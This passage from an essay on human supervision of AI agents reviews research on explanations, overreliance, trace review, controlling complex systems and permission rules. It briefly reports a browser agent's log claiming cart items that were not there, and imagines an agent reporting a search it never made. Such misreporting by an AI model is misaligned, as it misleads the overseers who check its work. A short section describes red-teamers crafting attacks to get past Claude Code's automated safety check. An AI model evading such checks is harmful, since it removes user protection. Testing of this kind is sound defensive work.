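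Kaur and colleagues explain this by satisficing. Someone with a chart quickly sees an answer that looks good enough and stops searching, while someone without one has to keep investigating. The short times fit this account, but the answers are weaker evidence for it because they were close to what guessing would produce. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40 percent, and the four groups with tools scored between 41 and 44. Three of the five options were meant to look plausible, so guessers would have picked a plausible one 60 percent of the time, and the groups with tools did so 55 to 65 percent of the time. Stronger evidence is that their plausible wrong answers were mainly the ones that looked most obvious in the charts.

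The control group also had access to explanations, because hints pointed its members to code that produced some of the same charts. They also read more documentation and wrote more code than the other groups. The experiment therefore compares ready-made charts with explanations that people had to produce themselves. People probably spent some of the extra 15 minutes programming, which may itself have taught them how the model behaved.

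The groups with tools in the experiment might have done better with a stronger incentive. Everyone received a $25 gift card regardless of their score, so participants had little reason to spend another ten minutes on the questions. A supervisor with money at stake might keep looking after finding a plausible answer.

Experience helped little. Participants had worked with machine learning for more than three years on average, but the more experienced were just as likely to satisfice as the less experienced. Those who had spent more hours with such tools chose the visually obvious wrong answer somewhat less often, though experience explained only about 9 percent of the variation in those choices. People who were less sure of their answers tended to be more accurate, so confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. These analyses were exploratory, and they covered participants' existing experience,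 not instruction in how to check a model.

### Reasons in plain language

Language models can give their reasons in sentences, which are easier to follow than charts. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such reasons help people who cannot check an answer themselves. The study had five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight AI answers to science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

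| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept answers, whether or not they were correct. Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning had the same effect, but in their figures the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Participants who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments on both sides.

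Participants rejected the most wrong answers when they saw two-sided arguments, perhaps because these gave them a specific objection to consider. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in the share accepted, from 54 to 47 percent, amounts to about seven judgements. Participants accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. They were also poor judges of what helped them. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers. They were right 56 percent of the time in those cases, compared with 67 percent when they found the reasoning unhelpful.

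Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar gap between preference and performance in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They showed 50 people solutions in six layouts and planted a single error in some of them. The favourite layout, a plan followed by its execution, got 26 percent of the votes, against 22 percent for plain step-by-step text. Yet people located the error in 95.5 percent of the faulty plain-text solutions and only 57.1 percent of the faulty solutions with a plan. They also wrongly reported errors in 7.7 percent of the correct plain-text solutions and 19.2 percent of the correct solutions with a plan.

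Each person judged each layout only once in this test, so these percentages come from few answers. The 19.2 percent, for example, is five answers out of 26. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps, and plain text may lose its advantage in solutions with 40 steps.

In an experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check a source or notice a contradiction, but a fluent, consistent explanation without sources gives them neither way to detect that an answer is wrong.

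### Reviewing a browser agent's work

An agent's trace is much longer than these explanations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and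 estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

These counts therefore measure how often the person and agent together got the task wrong, not how often people overlooked an error. Some participants noticed a flaw and accepted it. One who received five of the six tuna recipes called the result "probably good enough", which closely matches Simon's description of satisficing.

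The trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of it for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text described the result and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the result had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example, that nobody in the family would bring a guest to a museum.

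When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. Those who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A flowchart makes this mistake easy to make, because an agent can take sensible steps in a sensible order and still copy the wrong number. Participants took longest with the specification, however, and each summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the specification's higher score. The gap between 39 and 65 percent is also only six judgements out of 23.

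In the third study, twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with a new one that linked the specification to the full trace. With each display, half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73 percent with the original display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

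When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display instead of 271. But when they missed one, they were more confident in their judgement, rating their confidence at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The green check marks beside requirements marked as complete may be one reason. The researchers prepared these by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly claimed to meet still received a check mark.

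Studies of 12 people can show that experienced users miss errors of this kind and why, but they are too small to establish how often this happens or that the new display has no effect on accuracy. The 95 percent confidence interval for the display's effect on accuracy runs from about half a standard deviation worse to almost one better. The interval for the increase in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero, so that finding also needs a larger study.

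### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), provides the strongest evidence in favour of explanations. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If following an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people will often skip it and accept the AI's answer. If the explanation makes checking much easier, they will accept fewer wrong answers.

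Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced this overreliance. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right…") did not help on mazes of any size, because people still had to trace each move on the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Overreliance is therefore partly a choice that depends on the effort of checking and the reward for being right.

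In a further test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can detect an illegal move could reject the path without involving a person. Anyone who followed even the ordinary highlighted path could always see the AI's mistake, whereas explanations of real work often don't reveal mistakes, as with the agent's tidy final message about the law firm's accounts.

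An explanation can also change people's decisions without helping them check the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in some earlier studies, explanations may have improved results only by encouraging people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. Following such an AI more often raises average accuracy but doesn't help people catch its errors.

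*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise describes the evidence as mixed, with some explanations making AI support more efficient and others increasing overreliance. The checking rule suggests why. Suppose a supervisor's present check costs *c₀* and finds a share *d₀* of errors, while a check with a new display costs *c₁* and finds *d₁*. With *q* again the chance of an error and *L* the loss if it goes through, the display is worth using when

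*q* × (*d₁* − *d₀*) × *L* > *c₁* − *c₀*.

The left side is the extra loss she prevents, and the right side is the extra cost of her time. If she would not have checked at all without the display, *c₀* and *d₀* are both zero and the condition becomes the original checking rule. The condition does not include the amount of information on the screen. A display helps if it reveals enough more errors to justify the time spent reading it, or if it saves time without hiding too many errors.

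The highlighted path on a large maze does well on both speed and accuracy. The charts that Kaur and colleagues tested saved time but led to more wrong answers, which might be acceptable for a quick look at a model but not before using it to approve loans. By Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' figures, people using their final display found as many errors in slightly less time. The danger with that display is that a supervisor who feels surer of a wrong answer may skip a later check that would have caught it.

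### Two displays for the bookkeeper

Suppose the firm wants to help the bookkeeper catch duplicate payments. One in 500 invoices is a duplicate that the agent has missed. The invoice in front of her is for $4,800, and the firm would not get the money back if it paid a duplicate. If she approves the invoice unchecked, the expected loss is $9.60. She now searches the ledger, which takes five minutes, or $3 of her time, and catches 80 percent of duplicates.

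One vendor offers an annotated trace, with a reason for each of the agent's 40 steps and the statement "no duplicates found" near the end. At ten seconds a step, she needs six minutes and forty seconds to read it. The trace would reveal a duplicate only if the agent's description of its search contained a visible flaw, say one time in five.

Another vendor's display shows the invoice beside the most similar earlier payments to the same supplier, taken directly from the ledger. She can compare them in a minute and would recognise 70 percent of duplicates. All these figures are invented to illustrate how the condition works.

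| Method | Cost of her time | Duplicates found | Expected loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the ledger | $3.00 | 80% | $7.68 | $4.68 |
| Annotated trace | $4.00 | 20% | $1.92 | −$2.08 |
| Side-by-side records | $0.60 | 70% | $6.72 | $6.12 |

The annotated trace contains far more information, but reading it leaves her worse off than approving the invoice unchecked. Reading it after searching the ledger would not be worthwhile either, since it would take $4 of her time to prevent at most another $1.92 of expected losses. She would miss more duplicates by comparing the side-by-side records than by searching the ledger, but the time she saves is worth more than the extra expected losses. If she has to choose between the two, searching the ledger is better only for invoices above $12,000.

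To choose between the displays, the firm should plant some duplicates and count how many she finds per hour with each, rather than ask her which she likes. Participants in several of these experiments preferred, or found helpful, material that did not improve their judgement. In Kaur and colleagues' study, people who rated their tools as easier to use also put less effort into the task.

The side-by-side display works only if it shows the right records. If it relies on the agent to identify the supplier, and the agent mistakes it for a company with a similar name, the earlier payment will not appear and the invoice will look safe. The choice and order of the records can mislead her even when each one is accurate. Liu (2025) similarly warns in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines* that a correct answer from a conversational AI can still skew a decision by how it frames the options.

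The display also finds only the kinds of error its designers anticipated. It would not show that the agent had booked a new machine as a repair or used a price from an expired contract. The firm could add a comparison for each of these and for every other mistake it learns about. But each comparison takes time to read, and reading forty of them would take as much of her attention as reading the trace.

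## Why adjusting a complex system goes wrong

A better display can help the bookkeeper find mistakes the agent has already made. To stop the agent from repeating them, she has to adjust it. She notices a fault, finds its cause, chooses what to change, makes the change and checks the effect. Checking often reveals another fault, so these steps form a loop.

In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) similarly describe problem solving as six steps, from noticing a problem to evaluating the outcome, which people repeat as needed. They watched people manage a chocolate company, a semi-nomadic tribe and a series of wildfires in simulations, and found that errors can occur at every step. Dörner had earlier named one such error *encystment*: working on a small part of a problem in great detail while neglecting the main parts. A bookkeeper makes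 this error if she spends a morning perfecting the wording of an instruction when the main problem is an out-of-date price list.

Suppose the agent books a new $12,000 pump as a repair. The table that links descriptions to ledger accounts may connect the word "pump" with repairs. An example invoice she supplied may have misled the agent, or the agent may never have opened the purchase order. The model may also have guessed. Each cause would produce the same wrong entry but require a different change. She can make any of these changes, but she doesn't know which one is needed. Eiband finds a similar difficulty in everyday products, which can be so complex that users can't easily correct a faulty inference.

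| What she can change | A change for this fault | What else it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Book all machines as assets" | Rented machines, which the firm doesn't own |
| Examples | Add a correctly booked pump | Invoices that merely resemble the example |
| Settings | Require approval above $5,000 instead of $15,000 | The number of prompts she has to answer |
| Permissions | Block the repairs account | Real repairs, which the agent can no longer book |
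| Tools | Let the agent search the firm's list of machines | The length of the trace |
| Model version | Switch to a newer model | Every step |

If she makes three of these changes at once and the agent books the next machine correctly, she won't know which change worked. She could make one change at a time, but then she has to wait for the firm to buy another machine after each change, and it may buy only four a year.

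### Orders already on the way

Psychologists and management researchers studied how people control complex systems long before language models existed. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) used a board game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory that supply beer. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer takes weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. A player pays 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case owed to a customer. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much beer consumers buy.

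In Sterman's games, customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onward. Nothing else changed, but orders and stock swung widely. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, so a rise of four cases at the shop became a rise of 28 at the factory. Backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases, generally between weeks 20 and 25, and a few weeks later players had 40 cases of unwanted beer. The average team's costs were ten times those of a benchmark that Sterman computed by simulation. He discarded games with serious record-keeping errors, which left 11 of 48 games and 44 players. He thought this slightly skewed the sample toward people who understood the game.

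A simple rule explained 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders on average:

order = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × orders on the way).

Here *α* is the share of a shortage that the player tries to make up at once, and *β* is the share of orders still on the way that she takes into account. A player with *β* = 0 forgets each order until it arrives. The average *β* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a *β* above two-thirds. One factory manager with *α* = 0.65 and *β* = 0 ordered about two-thirds of his shortage in each of three weeks before any of it arrived. His orders reached 50 cases a week, and his stock later reached 69 cases. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

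The players' limited ability to calculate is not enough to explain these results, because Sterman's benchmark did much better with the same simple rule and the same limited information, with *α* and *β* both set to 1. Careless slips don't explain much either, since applying the players' own rules consistently in a simulation cut costs by only about 5 percent. Bounded rationality made some simple rule necessary, but the players could have used a much better one that included the orders on the way, which they had written on their own record sheets.

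When Sterman asked the players afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings. Sterman calls such errors *misperceptions of feedback*. Players overlooked the delayed effects of their past actions and blamed outside events when those effects arrived. Even a perfect forecast would not stop a player who forgets her earlier orders from ordering too much, though many players thought better forecasts would help.

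The bookkeeper could make the same mistake with approval prompts. Suppose she learns about duplicate payments from suppliers' monthly statements. A January statement shows two duplicates, so she lowers the amount above which the agent needs approval from $5,000 to $4,000. A week later another supplier's January statement shows one more, so she lowers it to $3,000, then to $2,000 after a third statement. But all three statements cover payments made before her first change. By the time the February statements show the effect of that change, she may be answering far more prompts than she needs to.

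### A factory with one control

The beer game combines delays with the decisions of other players. In a much simpler task, which Berry and Broadbent (1984) used in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, a person controls a simulated sugar factory by choosing the number of workers. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give its equation, which players never see:

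production now = 2 × workers − previous production.

Production is measured in thousands of tons and the workforce in hundreds of people, both on a scale from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also moves production up or down by 1,000 tons at random. The target is 9,000 tons, but 8,000 and 10,000 also count as hits.

Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons, and ignore the random part. If a player hires 800 workers, production rises to 10,000 tons (2 × 8 − 6 = 10), which is a hit. If she sensibly keeps what worked, production falls back to 6,000 (2 × 8 − 10 = 6). Holding production at exactly 9,000 tons takes 900 workers, but keeping 900 workers when production starts at 6,000 moves it to 12,000 and then back to 6,000. A player who judges 900 workers by the first result will therefore reject the number she eventually needs. She would do better to hire 700 workers, which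 brings production to 8,000, and then 800, which keeps it there.

Buchner and colleagues gave the task to 38 students. On average, they hit the target on 7.6 of their first 30 turns and 9.1 of the next 30, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. In *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, Fum and Stocco (2003) report similar scores of 7.3 and 9.3. When they lowered the target to 3,000 tons, the scores rose to 10.6 and 13.2. They explain this with a model in which people use simple tactics, such as repeating their last choice, that succeed more often at the lower target. Good results can therefore come from an easy target rather than from understanding the system.

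Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction made people better at answering questions, but it improved their control only if they also talked aloud as they worked. Anyone teaching users to adjust an AI system therefore has to test their ability to do it as well as their ability to explain it.

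Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better were worse at answering questions about it. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two competing kinds of learning, one of them unconscious. Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A person who soon reaches the target stays near it and sees few other situations, while the questions cover the whole system. In their experiments, people who hit the target more often had met fewer different situations, and people who had met more answered more questions correctly. Similarly, a bookkeeper whose AI agent handles ordinary invoices well may have little idea what to change when it mishandles an unusual one.

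Watching someone else is not enough either. Fum and Stocco describe a 1991 experiment by Berry in which people watched the experimenter run the factory before taking over. They did no better than complete beginners, even after two rounds of watching.

### Ten years as mayor

Funke, in *Solving Complex Problems*, describes how the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues asked 48 people to act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables. Each person governed for ten simulated years over eight two-hour sessions. The researchers asked them only to look after the town's prosperity in the short and long term, so they had to work out what that meant as well as how to achieve it.

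The town's funds, employment and industrial earnings all did worse under the weaker mayors than under the stronger ones. On some measures, even the strong mayors did worse than the experimenters, who knew the system. Scores on two intelligence tests did not predict success, but self-confidence did. Funke doubts that we can conclude much about intelligence from this, because the students who took part had a narrow range of test scores and nobody knew how reliable the measure of success was. Nobody had repeated the study when he wrote his review.

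Smaller simulations help separate the causes of failure. In one that Funke reviews, 54 students controlled the temperature of a cold store by turning a wheel that took effect after a delay. Only a fifth succeeded. Some students noticed the delay and planned ahead, while others turned the wheel again after every reading. In a fire-fighting simulation by Berndt Brehmer, the number of fire-fighting units made little or no difference as long as their combined efficiency stayed the same, but even a minimal delay in feedback was disastrous.

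Funke's own simulation of an ecosystem had just six variables. Delays and extra links between the variables both made people worse at understanding and controlling it, and the links seemed to do more harm. Another study he describes found that people also did worse as the number of variables rose. But size is a poor guide to how hard a system is to adjust. The sugar factory has only one control and one output, yet people miss its target on more than two turns in three.

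### What carries over to AI agents

As in the sugar factory, the effect of an instruction to an agent depends on what came before. "Use the same account as last time" works well if the last entry was right, and repeats the mistake if it was wrong. There are also delays, as there are with beer shipments. A shipment takes weeks to arrive, whereas a new instruction applies to the next invoice, but the bookkeeper finds out only later what the instruction did.

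She also has advantages that the players lacked. She knows accounting, whereas beer game players typically learn and play the game in 90 minutes. She can restore the old instructions if the new ones fail, though she may not be able to recover a payment already made. If the product has a test mode, she can run last year's invoices through the changed agent before it handles any money. The mayor of Lohhausen had no such way to test a policy before adopting it.

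In other ways her task is harder. The sugar factory has 12 settings and one equation that never changes. She could write an unlimited number of instructions, nobody can give her an equation that connects them with the agent's entries, and the vendor may replace the model. The old experiments therefore suggest which errors to look for, but not how often people who supervise AI make them.

### Judging a change by one case

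In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed ten people without AI expertise trying to improve a cooking chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants tried ideas as they occurred to them and seldom tested systematically. Many drew broad conclusions from one conversation, giving up on an instruction after a single failure or keeping it after a single success. They also tended to write as they would to another person, and were reluctant to give examples of what they wanted.

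Current models follow ordinary instructions much better than the one in this study, so poor wording probably matters less now. But one conversation is still not a good test. People may even stop testing earlier with a better model, because the first try succeeds more often.

Testing more cases raises another difficulty because people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but discover some of those criteria only by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this among nine practitioners in *Who Validates the Validators?* and called it *criteria drift*. Criteria drift adds new scales for judging outputs, whereas Simon's house-seller moves her aspiration level up and down a single scale of dollars.

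Criteria drift can make an improvement look like a failure. Suppose the bookkeeper grades 20 invoices and finds two errors. While grading, she notices that the agent often leaves out the delivery date, and decides to count this as an error. She changes one of the agent's instructions, grades another 20 invoices and finds four errors, three of which are missing dates. By her original standard, errors fell from two to one. To compare the two batches by her new criteria, she has to grade the first batch again.

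### Rules that allow almost any command

Users of Claude Code who tire of approval prompts can write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run matching commands without asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. It adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and "another 43%" allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or start other commands, so Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice.

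Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, about 97 percent of the people who wrote a rule had allowed almost anything. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, about half of them had, which means that 24 percent of all active command-line users had still largely removed the protection that the prompts were meant to give.

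The adjustment loop helps to explain how this could happen. The user notices a stream of prompts about Python. She writes a rule for Python, the prompts stop, and the change seems to have worked. She doesn't see the side effect until the agent runs a harmful program. A rule that names a single language also looks narrow, and working out what it allows takes more thought than writing it. The bookkeeper would make a similar mistake if she told her agent not to ask about payments to known suppliers, forgetting that a fraudster may send a known supplier's invoice with new bank details.

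Some users surely knew what they were doing. Anyone who allows every command can hardly have thought the rule was narrow, and a programmer working on a disposable machine may have nothing on it to protect. Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned on the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in that mode. These figures suggest that many people wanted fewer prompts and accepted the risk. But they come from a company promoting an automated replacement for the prompts, and they don't measure whether people understood the settings they chose. A researcher could test this by showing rule-writers ten commands and asking which ones their own rules would allow.

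### How many cases reveal an improvement

Suppose the agent makes an error on 10 percent of invoices, and a new instruction cuts this to 5 percent. How many invoices would the bookkeeper have to check to see the difference? By the usual standard, she should have only a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the 5 percent level) and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent power). The number of cases needed for each version is approximately

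*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen level and power. With *p₁* = 0.10 and *p₂* = 0.05, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 invoices for each version. At five minutes per invoice, checking all 860 would take nearly 72 hours.

A user is more likely to check only a handful of cases. If the bookkeeper checks ten invoices from each version, the better version will have fewer errors only 48 percent of the time. The two will tie 35 percent of the time, and the better version will look worse the remaining 17 or 18 percent. The old version also has a 35 percent chance of getting all ten right, so ten correct invoices after a change are weak evidence that the change did anything.

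The number of cases depends heavily on how reliable the agent already is.

| Error rate before and after the change | Cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | about 100 |
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 |

An agent that processes 60 invoices a day would take about three years to process 47,000. So the supervisor of a very reliable agent has almost no chance of learning from ordinary use whether a change halved the agent's remaining errors.

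She may not need so much certainty. If two instructions cost the same to use, she can keep the one that did better and toss a coin if they tie. Testing each instruction on ten invoices, she would pick the better one about 65 percent of the time, and with 50 invoices each, about 83 percent. That is a reasonable way to choose between two wordings, but a poor basis for letting the agent make payments without approval, where a wrong choice could be expensive.

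She can also save work by running the same invoices through both versions. If the new instruction corrects half the errors and causes none, about 160 invoices with known answers are enough to meet the usual standard. She needs more if it causes new errors. She should develop the instruction on other invoices, because if she keeps rewording it until those 160 come out right, she can no longer learn much from them about how it will handle new invoices.

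Anthropic and Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, took this precaution when they improved Claude Code's automated check. Apollo invented attacks that got past the check and shared some of them. Anthropic changed the check, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, shared and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

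The 2 percent is easy to overlook. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one gains 60 by catching half of those. But it also loses about 18 by missing 2 percent of the other 880, which cancels almost a third of the gain. Someone who retested only the old failures would have seen the gain but not the loss. The bookkeeper makes the same mistake if she tests a new instruction about machines only on invoices for machines.

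### Updates that undo what a supervisor has learned

Sometimes the vendor changes the system and the supervisor has to discover the effects. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the person and the system perform worse together. People learn which cases a system tends to get wrong and check its work on those. If the updated system fails on different cases, they keep trusting it on cases it used to get right and now gets wrong.

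For example, suppose a fifth of the firm's invoices are in foreign currencies, and the old agent gets half of these wrong and all the others right, for an error rate of 10 percent. The bookkeeper knows this, so she checks every foreign invoice carefully and catches every error. An update then halves the error rate to 5 percent but spreads the errors evenly over all invoices. If she still checks only the foreign ones, she catches a fifth of the errors, and 4 percent of all invoices now go through with errors.

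Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. By this measure, Anthropic's improved check scored about 98 percent on Apollo's unseen attacks. The bookkeeper would find this figure more useful than the average accuracy vendors usually advertise, because it shows how far she can rely on what she has already learned.

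An update can also change what an earlier adjustment does. For example, an update made the automated check the default in Claude Code. While the check is on, the software ignores any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because commands covered by such a rule would otherwise skip the check. This protects people who wrote broader rules than they intended. But the rules remain in their settings files and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who turns the check off a year later may have forgotten that she let the agent run any Python program.

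The bookkeeper can catch some of these surprises early by keeping her 160 invoices and running them through the agent after every update. Otherwise she will learn about the new version's weaknesses only when it makes mistakes with the firm's money.

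## What training can teach a supervisor

A training course won't give the bookkeeper more hours or attention. It can still make her a better supervisor if she learns to take in more at each glance, as chess players learn to do.

### Larger units, same capacity

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied three players, ranging from a novice to a master. The players copied chess positions that stayed in view and, in a second task, rebuilt positions from memory after seeing them for five seconds. Chase and Simon used the players' successive glances and long pauses to infer which pieces a player had taken in together, and called these groups *chunks*. A master may see a castled king with its rook and three pawns as a single chunk, while a beginner has to remember five separate pieces.

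After looking at a chess position from a real game for five seconds, masters can put back nearly all the pieces, good amateurs about half, and novices about a third. But when Chase and Simon placed the same pieces at random, players of every strength put back only three or four on average. In a later experiment, people mostly rebuilt positions from no more than three chunks, but a master's chunk could contain up to 15 pieces. Expertise had made the chunks larger without letting players remember many more of them.

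The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 meta-analysis in which experts kept a slight but robust advantage even on random boards, apparently because such boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

An experienced bookkeeper probably reads invoices in a similar way. She may see at once that a $12,000 pump doesn't belong under repairs, whereas a trainee would have to look up the rule. But chunks are very specific. By the usual estimate, a chess master knows about 50,000 of them, and masters recall a position less well when it is mirrored. A bookkeeper who has learned to spot her colleagues' mistakes, such as swapped digits, may therefore be no better at spotting an agent's, such as a well-written report on a search it never made.

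### Whether AI systems let expertise develop

Years of experience do not always produce expertise. Daniel Kahneman, who catalogued biases, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals at work, started with opposing views of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

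Medicine and firefighting are fairly regular in this sense, but the future price of a single stock is nearly unpredictable. A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player, for example, loses many hands, but the best moves reliably improve her chances. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

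An AI agent can be unreliable and still meet the condition of regularity if its errors follow a pattern. If most of them occur on foreign-currency invoices, the currency is an excellent cue for the bookkeeper, but if they are spread evenly, the bookkeeper can learn only how often they occur. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes research in which language models' fabrications clustered at the limits of the models' knowledge. This pattern helps a supervisor who knows where those limits are, though that knowledge may no longer apply once the vendor replaces the model.

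Feedback is harder to get, because a supervisor learns about an error only if somebody catches it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) suggests that feedback matters a great deal. In some well-known experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even though it was more accurate than people. But they chose only once whether to rely on it and never learned how their choice turned out. In later experiments, people made many such choices and used the AI selectively, and in one of these experiments their strategy was close to the best possible.

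People can also learn something about an AI system's reliability without being told the right answers, by watching how it does on questions they are sure about. The bookkeeper could judge her agent by its work on suppliers she has known for years. But she would learn least about its work on unfamiliar invoices, where she most needs to know. Steyvers and Kumar also caution that some laboratory tasks are simple enough to master without much learning.

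A firm can create feedback by planting errors. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 invoices and handles 60 a day, it takes about 333 working days to produce 20 errors, and the bookkeeper will not notice them all. She can check a practice file of 100 invoices with 20 planted errors in a little over eight hours, at five minutes per invoice, and a trainer can give her the answer after every one. But she gets used to finding an error in every five invoices, and may search less patiently when there is one in 1,000.

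### What a supervisor has to learn

*Learning support* is instruction, practice, feedback or aids intended to help a person monitor and adjust a system better. The right kind depends on what the person has to learn.

| What to learn | Example for the bookkeeper | Suitable learning support |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Which entries in the account table affect which invoices | Instruction with demonstrations |
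| Where it fails | It often misreads foreign currencies | Guided examples of failure |
| How to check efficiently | Search the ledger before reading the agent's reasons | Practice on planted errors with feedback, and a checklist that the trainer gradually withdraws |
| When her own attention is failing | She has approved 30 drafts without opening an invoice | A simulated working day with very few planted errors |

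A supervisor's *mental model* is her knowledge of how the system works and where it fails. She can have a good mental model and still check the system badly, just as someone can know the rules of the road and drive carelessly. Trainers therefore need to test her knowledge and her checking separately.

### Explaining how a music recommender works

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people adjust a system better when they know how it works. The technology is now old, but the 62 participants spent five days adjusting internet radio stations they had set up themselves. Only one participant knew any computer science. Participants could rate songs, or tell a station to prefer or avoid music that matched certain words.

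Every participant had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them also spent 15 minutes learning how the program used their instructions, including how it determined that two artists were similar and where its descriptive words came from. Someone who understood this could work out that a rare word such as "Merseybeat" would steer a station better than a common one such as "oldies".

Kulesza and colleagues then asked six questions about which action would achieve a given goal. The people with extra instruction scored higher straight after the tutorial and again five days later. Using the stations for five days did not significantly improve either group's scores, but it raised the average confidence of people without the extra instruction from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They were then almost as confident in their understanding as the instructed group, which averaged 5.3, although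 they still understood less.

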